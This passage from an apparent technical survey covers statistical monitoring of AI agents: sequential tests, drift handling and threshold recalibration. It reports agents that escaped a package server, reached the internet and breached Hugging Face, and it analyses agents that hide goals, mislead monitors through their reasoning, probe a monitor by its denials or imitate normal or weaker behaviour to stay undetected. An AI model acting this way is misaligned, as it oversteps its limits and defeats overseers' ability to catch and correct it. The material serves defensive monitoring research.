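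An operator can therefore check the wealth after every step and raise an alarm when it reaches $100, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the agent works. Repeating an ordinary test at every step doesn't keep the total below a fixed limit, because each repetition adds another chance of error. In the example, four flagged steps within the first 20 raise an alarm, and if the bettor keeps playing, the wealth after step 20 is about $323. Three flagged steps raise an alarm only if they all come within the first eight steps.

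An e-process suits a single session better than an endless stream. During 1,000 normal steps, a typical bettor's wealth shrinks to about $2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the agent's behaviour changes then, the wealth takes about 710 steps to reach $100, compared with 112 steps for a bettor who has just started.

An e-detector avoids the problem by adding a new bettor with $1 at every step and raising an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches b. After t steps, the bettors have brought in t dollars in total, so their expected combined wealth is at most t while the agent behaves normally. Their wealth is at least b when the alarm sounds, so the average time to a false alarm is at least b steps. CUSUM is a similar method that tracks only the most successful bettor.

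A detector can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, one that raises an alarm at the first step half the time, and otherwise waits 20,000 steps, has an average run length of just over 10,000. It would be useless to an operator who restarts it for every session. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) proved that e-detectors rule out this behaviour. With the threshold at b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b, or 1% within 100 steps if b is 10,000. If the session length is uncertain or depends on the data, the bound uses its expected value in place of t. Ramdas also proved the converse, that any alarm rule with this stronger guarantee is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

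An operator might prefer to cap the total chance of ever raising a false alarm, as an e-process does. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that when neither normal nor changed behaviour is known in advance, this cap makes the expected delay infinite, because the detector has some chance of never reporting a real change. The agent's behaviour after a change might have been another agent's normal behaviour from the start, and in most such cases the cap requires the detector never to raise an alarm. If the operator sets a minimum average run length instead, the delay is again roughly the logarithm of that run length divided by the divergence, provided that the detector has seen enough normal behaviour before the change.

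Some changes cannot be detected by any method. Under Ramdas's characterization, harmful patterns in independent observations are detectable only if each one makes some event, over a finite number of observations, more probable than any normal pattern does. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves the related result that if a score has the same distribution before and after a change, any test based on that score alone is no more likely to raise an alarm after the change than without it. This is why the order of tool calls could not reveal the backdoor in the earlier example.

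### Sequential tests on language-model scores

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting approach to agents. A verifier, usually another language model, scores the agent's steps, and the method uses these scores to predict during the run whether the final answer will be wrong. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, using a logistic regression fitted at each step to a few hundred past runs with known outcomes.

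An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so an alarm threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. E-valuator instead sets its threshold from a calibration set. It records the highest value the ratio reached in each successful run, then picks a threshold that, with high confidence, no more than the chosen share of successful runs would ever cross. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only its maximum. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs.

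Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions, with two agents that call tools and a model that reasons step by step. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they allowed a method to flag at most 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
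| Betting threshold on the estimated ratio | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| One calibrated threshold on the score | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the methods that kept to the limit. The single calibrated threshold had a false alarm rate of only 12%, against a limit of 40%, so it caught fewer failures partly because it was set too cautiously. On another dataset, MATH, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. In one comparison on MATH, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of correct answers from 57% to 49%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

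These tests measured failure rather than harm, and they allowed far more false alarms than an operator could accept when harm is rare. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest detecting harmful runs early as a future use.

A simpler method may work as well as E-valuator. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The threshold was calibrated on complete outputs, so its false-alarm guarantee covers every check in a sequence. The tests covered mathematical solutions, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful and harmless answers.

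On the mathematics problems, the high-confidence version of the fixed threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the version of E-valuator described above, and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. Another version of E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at targets of 5% and 10% for one of the two models. The delays are hard to compare because Schirmer and colleagues averaged them only over the unsafe outputs each monitor caught. A monitor that catches additional, difficult cases late will have a longer average delay than one that misses them.

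The single threshold did poorly on HotpotQA but well in the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, and the quality of the scores may explain the difference. For HotpotQA, a general language model wrote down a probability of success after each tool call, while Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to judge mathematical steps. If one bad step produces a very low score, adding up evidence helps little. Near a false-alarm target of 30%, all their monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions with the trained judge's scores, but only about half with the answering model's confidence in its own words. On the conversations, where the safety model had no training for this kind of monitoring, every method caught less than 80% of the harmful cases.

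Neither method removes the base-rate problem. In the worked deployment, a guarantee of at most 1% false alarms per session still allows 1,000 false alarms a day, because it covers all the checks within a session but there are still 100,000 sessions a day. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be the 0.008% calculated earlier.

Proving such a low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, E-valuator needs at least 765 successful runs for a limit of 1%, and about 163,000 for a limit of 0.008%. With fewer runs, its threshold becomes infinite and it never raises an alarm. The lower limit also slows detection within a session. For a bettor who knows the true distributions, it raises the alarm threshold from $100 to $12,500. If the share of flagged steps rises from 1% to 5% at the start of a session, the bettor needs about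 228 steps to reach $12,500, compared with 112 to reach $100.

### How well agents fit the theory

The formula for delay assumes that observations are independent. An agent's steps often aren't, because an agent that hits an error tends to retry the same command. Suppose these retries make flagged steps come in groups of three. One innocent error early in a session then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 125, enough to raise an alarm at the $100 threshold, although the bettor has received only one piece of evidence. The long-run share of flagged steps can still be 1%, so checking that share would not reveal the problem.

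An operator can count a group of retries as one observation or set the threshold from whole sessions, as E-valuator does. Saha and Ramdas also build detectors for a simple kind of dependence, in which the probability of each outcome depends on the previous one. Song points out that a nonparametric method, which makes no assumption about the shape of a distribution, may still need independent observations.

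The classical theory also concerns a single stream, such as the output of one machine. If each session in the worked deployment has 50 steps, an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 that restarts in every session could raise up to 500 false alarms a day. It would react too late to a moderate change, because the expected delay of 223 steps is more than four times the length of a session. Only a drastic change, such as a rise to 50% of steps being flagged, would usually produce an alarm before the session ended.

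Joining all the sessions into one stream makes a change across every session quick to detect, but hides a change in a single session. The stream has 5 million steps a day, so one false alarm a month corresponds to an average run length of 150 million steps. If a faulty update raises the share of flagged steps from 1% to 5% in every session, the delay is about 456 steps, or 8 seconds of traffic. If the same change happens in only one session, the overall share rises from 1% to 1.00004%, which no method could detect in a useful time. An operator can look for changes at several levels by keeping separate sums for each model version, customer or type of task, as long as the thresholds account for the number of sums.

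Misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent suits this approach well. In Vaid's networks without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. A CUSUM designed for a sudden rise of that size would need results from about 69 agents to detect it, if false alarms were limited to an average of one per 10,000 agents. This assumes that the monitor recognises every cheat and that the agents are independent, though the second assumption is doubtful when agents copy each other.

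CUSUM's advantage over a control chart depends on the change persisting. An agent may need only one step to delete a database or send a secret to an outside server. Later evidence comes too late to prevent the harm, so the monitor has to detect the act from that step and the ones before it. In the betting example, a flag on a single step multiplies the wealth by only 5, and the alarm threshold is $100. A single observation would justify an alarm on its own only if it were at least 100 times more likely in harmful behaviour than in normal behaviour.

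The monitor must also act before the tool runs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, so an action may already be complete when the service detects a problem. Stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. A report that the service has paused a request confirms that it registered a block, but execution may not have stopped. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

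### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide a real case in which misbehaviour lasted long enough for a monitor to detect it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk by the company:

- On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task attacked an internal server for software packages. The attack failed, but the agent found that it could write files there. Other agents later used the server as a message board.
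- On 26 May, agents made the server fetch outside content for them, which gave them indirect access to the internet.
- On 26 June, they exploited a previously unknown flaw to run commands on it.
- On 4 July, their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage.

A running count of sessions that wrote files to the package server might have shown this change within days. But an operator would have had to decide in advance to track it, and nobody knew in May that the server would matter. A CUSUM of some other quantity, such as failed tasks, might have stayed flat.

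According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account that safeguards it already used elsewhere would probably have flagged the agents, but it had switched them off for testing.

OpenAI also said that the monitoring system it had by the time of that account would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop them. The early warning matters because the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

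This is some evidence that the system could have detected this attack in time, but weaker evidence that it would detect the next one. OpenAI reached its conclusion after the incident, when it knew what the agents had done. A single attack also can't show how many false alarms a system raises, and a low enough threshold would have caught the agents at any time. The lead of more than a day would be more informative alongside the number of alarms the same threshold produces in a month of ordinary traffic.

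An early alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI received two warnings well before the breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models had reached the internet, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the work did not need to stop. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI staff who receive a high-priority alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

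## When normal behaviour changes

The detection methods described so far assume that normal behaviour stays the same until misbehaviour begins. But companies keep giving their agents new models, tools and tasks. Most of these changes are innocent, yet they can set off false alarms or make misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Four things that can change

The tasks can change while the agent stays the same. If a company opens its coding agent to the finance department, the agent starts reading spreadsheets, which looks unusual next to reference data from software work. *ConfGuard* (2026) simulated a similar mismatch with a monitor for agents that help maintain machines. The monitor was supposed to escalate at most 5% of a healthy machine's readings, and it escalated 2.1% to 3.4% on average when the calibration data came from similar machines. When the machines switched between operating conditions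 that the calibration data did not include, the average rose to 4.0%, and one of the ten simulated runs reached 6.1%.

The agent can change too, through a new model, prompt or tool. If the reference data contains no calls to a new tool, even routine use of it looks anomalous.

What counts as harmful can change even when the agent's activity doesn't. Suppose a company used to let agents deploy with any working access token and now forbids it. Some sessions that were allowed before are now violations, but the logs look the same, so no statistical test on them could detect the change. The operator knows about the new rule, but has to rewrite the monitor's instructions and relabel old test cases.

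Finally, the monitor can change. If it is a language model that the operator rents from another company, an unannounced update can shift its scores while the agents behave as before.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can be sudden, as when a new model replaces the old one overnight. It can also be gradual, as when users learn to trust an agent and give it longer tasks each month. An agent with long-term memory can also drift as its experience accumulates. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), this can happen over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. Finally, drift can recur, as when an accounting agent closes the books at the end of every month. An operator can handle that case by keeping the old data and comparing each month-end with earlier ones.

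Drift can make malware detectors much less effective. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Mixing the years had let the classifiers learn from variants of malware families that would not yet have existed at the time of training.

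The realistic test also changed which classifier looked best. A neural network did worse than one of the other two in the first few months but held up better over the two years. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even when they are retrained.

Pendlebury and colleagues also warn against collecting good and bad examples from different periods, because a classifier can then learn to recognise the period. The same could happen to an agent monitor if its harmful transcripts came from an old model and its harmless ones from a new one. The size of the drop may not carry over to agents, because malware authors change their programs partly to escape detection, while most changes in agents have other causes.

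### The updating dilemma

If an operator compares new activity with a fixed reference, false alarms increase as normal behaviour moves away from it. Updating the reference prevents this, but it can also cause the detector to treat harmful behaviour as normal if that behaviour develops slowly.

A common way to update is an exponentially weighted average. Let xₜ be the agents' average suspicion score in hour t, measured in standard deviations, and let mₜ be the reference:

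mₜ = 0.99 mₜ₋₁ + 0.01 xₜ

The monitor raises an alarm when the gap gₜ = xₜ − mₜ₋₁ reaches 3. Ignore random variation for the moment, and suppose the score rises by r every hour. The reference closes 1% of the gap each hour while the score adds r to it:

gₜ₊₁ = 0.99 gₜ + r

The gap stops growing when 1% of it equals r, so it levels off at 100r. A steady rise of less than 0.03 standard deviations per hour therefore never raises an alarm. At 0.02 per hour, the score climbs 20 standard deviations in 1,000 hours (about six weeks), but the gap never exceeds 2.

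A rise that fast would be detected because the scores vary randomly. With a gap of 2, an upward fluctuation of one standard deviation triggers an alarm, and fluctuations at least that large occur in about 16% of hours. Slower drift goes undetected. The table shows a rise of 0.001 per hour with normally distributed scores.

| Hours since the drift began | Total rise | Hours with an alarm, fixed reference | Hours with an alarm, updated reference |
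|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.19% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 16% | 0.19% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 50% | 0.19% |

After four months, the fixed reference produces an alarm every two hours. If the drift is harmless, all of these alarms are false. The updated reference produces about 1.3 alarms a month instead of one, so if the drift is harmful, the operator will probably not notice it.

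Giving new data a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01 would reveal steady rises as slow as 0.003 per hour. But the reference would adapt more slowly to harmless changes. If a new model raised the score by five standard deviations, alarms would continue for about three weeks instead of two days.

The operator can keep a fixed reference alongside the updated one. After 3,000 hours in the example, the score is 0.1 above the updated reference but 3 above the fixed one, which reveals a slow change that the operator should investigate. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift detector for agents, has a similar safeguard. It scores prompts by their similarity to stored examples, and it tests both the original and proposed sets before adopting new examples based on user feedback. Keeping two references gives no statistical guarantee, and the fixed one becomes less useful as legitimate changes accumulate.

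### Detecting that the data have changed

A method called ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts how much history it keeps. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, developed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data would change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and looks for a point that divides it into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it drops the older part; otherwise the window grows. For n₀ older and n₁ newer values between 0 and 1, and n values in total, the difference needed is proportional to

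√[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

The operator chooses δ, which limits false alarms. Bifet and Gavaldà explain in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* that if the average has not changed within the window, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at most δ at each step. If the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than twice the threshold for shortening the window, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ. Because δ limits false alarms only at each step, they can still add up over a long stream. The method also assumes that the values are independent.

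ADWIN makes no assumption about how the values are distributed, so it detects changes more slowly. With δ at 1%, it would need several thousand steps to detect a rise in the share of flagged steps from 1% to 5%. A CUSUM designed for that rise needs about 223 steps at an average run length of 10,000. ADWIN also treats a recurring change as new if it has already dropped the data from the last occurrence.

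Drift detectors often track a model's error rate, which requires true labels. ADWIN can track any number, so it can use a monitor's scores without labels. But *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) cautions that it is difficult to tell real drift from noise with any detector.

Conformal test martingales offer a stronger guarantee. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The method ranks each new observation's score among all the scores so far and expresses the rank as a number p between 0 and 1. If the order of the observations carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The method places one bet that the ranks will be unusually high and another that they will be unusually low, and keeps some money in reserve. For example, a p of 0.9 multiplies the money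 bet on high ranks by 1.4 and the money bet on low ranks by 0.6.

This wealth is an e-process, so an alarm threshold of $100 again keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% at most. Unlike CUSUM, the method does not require the operator to know the distribution of the scores. Slow drift is also less likely to go undetected, because the comparison covers the whole history. During a steady rise, the newest score exceeds the average of all earlier ones by half the total rise, so the gap keeps growing.

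Vovk and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned to predict the quality of white wines and then received red ones. The alarm came after a median of 55 red wines when the score was a neural network's prediction error, and after 29 when it was each wine's distance from the nearest training example. The faster alarm shows only that the wines are different, and the model might still predict their quality well enough not to need retraining. People who monitor agents face the same choice. A test on an agent's inputs detects new kinds of tasks, while a test on its errors shows whether the agent handles them badly but requires labels.

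The method only partly resolves the updating dilemma. In some of the wine tests, the evidence stopped growing once the history contained enough red wines for them to count as normal. A weekly cycle in agent activity could also cause an alarm even though nothing new had happened, because the order of the sessions would carry information.

### Adjusting the threshold as data arrive

Another approach keeps the false-alarm rate constant instead of looking for the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule for this. The rule adjusts the width of a predicted range of values so that the true value falls outside it at a chosen rate. In an agent monitor, a false alarm takes the place of a value outside the range.

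Suppose the operator wants to flag a share α of harmless sessions. The monitor sets its threshold so that a share αₜ of past harmless scores lies above it. After each harmless session, it updates that share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged the session and 0 if it did not. After a false alarm, the monitor therefore needs stronger evidence to raise another alarm, and after each session without a false alarm, it needs slightly less. The step size γ determines how fast it adapts.

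Gibbs and Candès proved that, however the data change, the false-alarm rate over T harmless sessions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With α at 1% and γ at 0.005, the value used in the paper's experiments, this is about 199/T. The worked deployment has 99,990 harmless sessions a day, so its false-alarm rate on the first day would be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The guarantee covers only the average over the stream, a weakness that *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also points out. In the worked deployment, half the alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.008%. With that rate as the target and the same γ, a single false alarm would push αₜ below zero, and the monitor would then raise no alarms for about 12,300 sessions (roughly three hours), whatever the agents did. A γ of 0.000008 would avoid this, but the bound would then take over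 40 years to guarantee a rate within 0.008 percentage points of the target. This is a worst case, and the rate may settle much sooner on real data. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a later method that adapts to the size of the change and has bounds on its short-term performance.

*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost and carbon emissions of agents, tested the original rule on an agent workload. It set a limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The limit was supposed to cover 90% of cases but covered 98.8%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily. Updating the limit with Gibbs and Candès's rule brought coverage down to 90.0%.

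This method works well for costs because the true value is known as soon as a call finishes. For harm, somebody has to review each alarm to find out whether it was false. If the operator skips the review and counts every alarm as false, the method will keep the total number of alarms constant, even when agents misbehave more. If 2% of sessions became harmful and the monitor kept flagging 1% of all sessions, it would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

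### Recalibrating after a release

When operators know the date of a change, they can recalibrate the monitor at that point. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter response when a provider releases a new version of an agent's model. The agent would be suspended, and the old description of its normal behaviour would be discarded and a new one built before it resumed work.

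Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens without recalibration. They trained activation probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. In the worst case, when the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the worked deployment, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

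In another test, updating from one instruction-trained Mistral model to the next cut recall from 74% to 37%. Such a drop is more dangerous than many false alarms, because the operator sees fewer alarms and may take that as a good sign.

Operators who checked only AUROC would have missed both problems, since it changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 tests. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes many more harmless prompts over the threshold.

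Many of the large changes in this study came from turning a base model into an instruction-trained one, which is a bigger step than an ordinary release. Of the eight updates between models that already had such training, one more than doubled false alarms, one halved recall and six had smaller effects. The probes also classified single prompts, not agent sessions. Still, an operator can't assume that a threshold will work after an update. Naagarajan and Streif found a milder effect in agents. Changing how randomly the model chose its words lowered their detector's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793, and using new trusted runs raised it to 0.814.

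The repair takes little work if the operator has saved some harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 of them through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% again. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Recall did not always return to its earlier level. With the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. An operator therefore also needs saved harmful examples to find out what the monitor now misses.

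Resetting the threshold on live traffic is riskier than resetting it on saved prompts. Shire and Kim tried a method that keeps the share of flagged traffic the same before and after the update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time as the update, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, compared with 35% to 72% after a reset on saved prompts. The extra harmful prompts would have increased the share of traffic flagged, so the method raised the threshold as though the update had caused the increase.

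### When the monitor itself changes

Recalibrating on release dates doesn't help if nobody announces the release. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines this problem for companies that use a language model, called a judge, to grade their AI product's answers. A falling grade may mean that the product has got worse or that the judge's provider has made the judge stricter.

Li's solution is a set of anchors, which are saved answers with fixed human grades. After every fifth new answer, the current judge regrades a randomly chosen anchor. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's grades on them move away from the human grades, the judge has changed.

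Li compared three ways of monitoring that gap, using 60 simulated streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 answers, and any change came after the first 300. In one condition, a more lenient model replaced the judge, and in another, the same judge model received a stricter prompt. Each table cell gives the result for general assistant answers first, then for summaries.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient model detected | Strict prompt detected |
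|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, checks at every new observation whether recent grades differ from the baseline at the 5% significance level. Because it repeats an ordinary test so often, its total false-alarm rate far exceeds 5%. Some of its apparent detections came before the change. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms low after calibration on 60 unchanged streams but missed most of the switches to the lenient model. The e-process needed no such calibration and caught most changes, but it was slow, taking a median of about 500 answers to detect the lenient model.

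The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge before the company blames the product. Li's rule is to blame the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the product's own monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards. With that number set to 300, the rule correctly identified the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these runs, but the rule is still to blame the judge, because the grades of a judge that has changed are no longer reliable evidence that the product has got worse. With a wait of 50 answers and only 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product.

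For an agent monitor, the anchors would be saved transcripts whose labels reviewers have agreed on. They would need to cover many kinds of task, because a change that affects only one kind is hard to detect in a mixed set. Reviewers would also have to relabel them whenever the policy changed.

### What the record cannot show

An operator can check the agent in a similar way, by giving it a fixed set of tasks again. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift as the probability that two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering, refusing or asking a person:

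D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

If 30 of 1,000 saved requests lead to a different outcome, D is 3%, and the operator knows which 30 to inspect. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

Together with the operator's own records, these checks can narrow down the cause of a change:

| What changed | Scores on saved transcripts | Actions on saved tasks | Record that can confirm it |
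|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Same | Same | Customer and usage records |
| The agent | Same | Different | Release log for its model, prompt and tools |
| The policy | Same | Same | Earlier versions of the policy |
| The monitor | Different | Same | Release log for its model and prompt |

Knowing the cause of a change still doesn't show whether it is harmless. Suppose token searches rise from 1% to 5% of an agent's steps. The company may be replacing all its old tokens, or a new model may have started searching for tokens it has no permission to use. If the logged steps look the same in both cases, no test on the log can distinguish them.

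Song gives an example from another field in which outside information helped explain a change. Researchers used Bluetooth signals to record which of 96 people were near each other on each of 232 days. A statistical scan found a change in the pattern on 15 December 2004. The signals alone didn't explain it, but the academic calendar showed that the date fell in the week of final exams.

A release log can explain the timing of a change in the same way, but a release can also introduce misbehaviour. To find out whether the new behaviour is harmful, somebody has to examine a sample of it. Suppose the monitor in the worked deployment flags 5,000 sessions a day after an update, up from about 1,000, and reviewers read 100 of them at random and find no harm. Most of the increase is then harmless, but the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is 3%, or 150 sessions a day, compared with the 8 that the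 monitor normally catches. Even with no harm found in 1,000 flagged sessions, the limit would be 15 a day, almost twice the usual number.

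## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

Drift usually has causes unrelated to the monitor, but an adaptive adversary chooses its behaviour based on what it knows about the detector. The detector's results against earlier attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will detect the next one.

### Outsiders and agents that conceal

Security researchers describe an adversary by what it knows, what it can change and what it wants. In agent monitoring, the adversary can be an outsider who plants instructions in text the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. The adversary can also be the agent itself, if it pursues a goal its operator did not give it and hides the evidence.

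| | Outsider who hijacks an agent | Agent that conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Often the monitor's published design, rarely the operator's logs | Its task, its tools and whatever it has read about the monitor |
| Can change | Some of the text the agent reads | Its tool calls and written reasoning |
| Wants | Usually something specific, such as customer data | Possibly something the operator has not thought of |

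A hijacked agent may not be trying to hide anything. Its reasoning may mention the planted instructions, and its tool calls may clearly not fit the user's request. An agent that is trying to hide its actions can write reasoning that misleads the monitor. A hijacked agent can also do this if the planted instructions tell it to hide what it does.

Researchers usually assume that the adversary knows the detector well, because designs leak. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a study of random audits, assumes that the adversary knows the audit rule and its probabilities, but not the random draws. An agent can also learn about a monitor while working, for example from the denials that Anthropic's auto mode returns. Handing control to the user after three denials in a row limits how much an agent can learn this way.

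### When no detector can beat chance

Three assumptions together make detection impossible:

1. The adversary knows what normal sessions look like in the monitor's records.
2. It can produce records with exactly the same distribution.
3. It can do harm while producing them.

Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends only on the session's record and any random numbers the monitor draws. If harmful and harmless sessions produce records with the same distribution, they trigger alarms equally often. Recall then equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is 0.5, however capable the monitor is. The worked deployment has 10 harmful sessions a day, so a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch one every ten days on average.

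*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a similar result for models that hide their abilities. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one leaves no behavioural trace for any evaluator to find. To fool a particular evaluator, it only has to imitate the weaker model in the respects that evaluator checks. Similarly, if a detector logs only tool names, an agent can call the usual tools with any arguments without being flagged.

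An imperfect imitation may be good enough. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions of records, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An alarm is one such event, so

recall − false-positive rate ≤ d

If d is 0.05, no monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.008% can catch more than about 5% of harmful sessions. Such a monitor could catch 80% of them only if d were at least 0.8.

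The argument applies to some adversaries better than others. Premise 1 is doubtful for an outsider who has never seen the operator's logs. An agent without memory can't compare its session with others, although agents can share notes, as those that hacked Hugging Face did on a message board. Keeping the detector secret helps only until the secret leaks. Randomizing the monitor's choices is more robust, because an adversary who knows the method still can't predict the next choice.

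Premise 2 requires the agent to control everything the monitor records. An agent writes its own reasoning and calls, but not the logs of the servers it contacts, unless it breaks into them. Its control over its reasoning may be growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase a model's control over what it writes while reasoning. Better base models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

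Operators can do more about premise 3 than about the others. Stealing data means sending it somewhere, so an operator who blocks outside connections by default forces a thief to take an unusual step. The premise still holds for an agent that hides a backdoor in an ordinary edit, as long as the monitor sees only the order of calls. If the monitor also reads the edited code, the agent has to write a flaw that the monitor can't recognise.

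### Measuring the harm that goes unnoticed

To avoid triggering an alarm, an adversary has to stay close to normal behaviour, which can limit the damage it does. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed judging detectors by how much damage an undetected adversary can do. Their detectors use a physical model of a plant to predict each sensor reading and raise an alarm if the actual reading differs too much from the prediction.

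One detector caught every attack in a first round of tests on a water-treatment testbed. Urbina and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who keeps the attack below any threshold the operator picks. Recall against this attacker is zero by definition, so an ROC curve is useless. They instead plotted how the most harm the attacker can do per unit of time without raising an alarm varies with the average time between false alarms.

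The two control charts described earlier differ widely on this measure. Suppose an adversary can set the agents' average suspicion score exactly, in standard deviations above normal, and does harm in proportion to it. Shewhart's chart allows a score of just under 3 every hour, or just under 3,000 in total over 1,000 hours. CUSUM keeps a running total of the scores, subtracts 0.5 each hour, and raises an alarm at 4.8, so it allows a total of 0.5 × 1,000 + 4.8, or about 505. The two methods have nearly the same rate of false alarms, but the adversary can do about six times as much harm under Shewhart's chart.

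Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern with a real water tank. The attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the true one, and needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the two to make the tank overflow. A test that judged each reading separately prevented the overflow only at thresholds that caused very many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

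A better model of normal behaviour also helped. In an attack on the water's acidity, the attacker needed over five minutes to reach a damaging level against the most detailed model, and under three against the others. No model could prevent the damage for ever. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), a later work on this problem, describes a system that warns operators when an attack they can't see would probably succeed.

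For agents, the equivalent measure might be the number of customer records an agent could copy each week without raising an alarm. This measure suits harm that accumulates, but if one call can delete a database, the operator needs to know whether the agent could make that call even once without raising an alarm.

### Passing a test once

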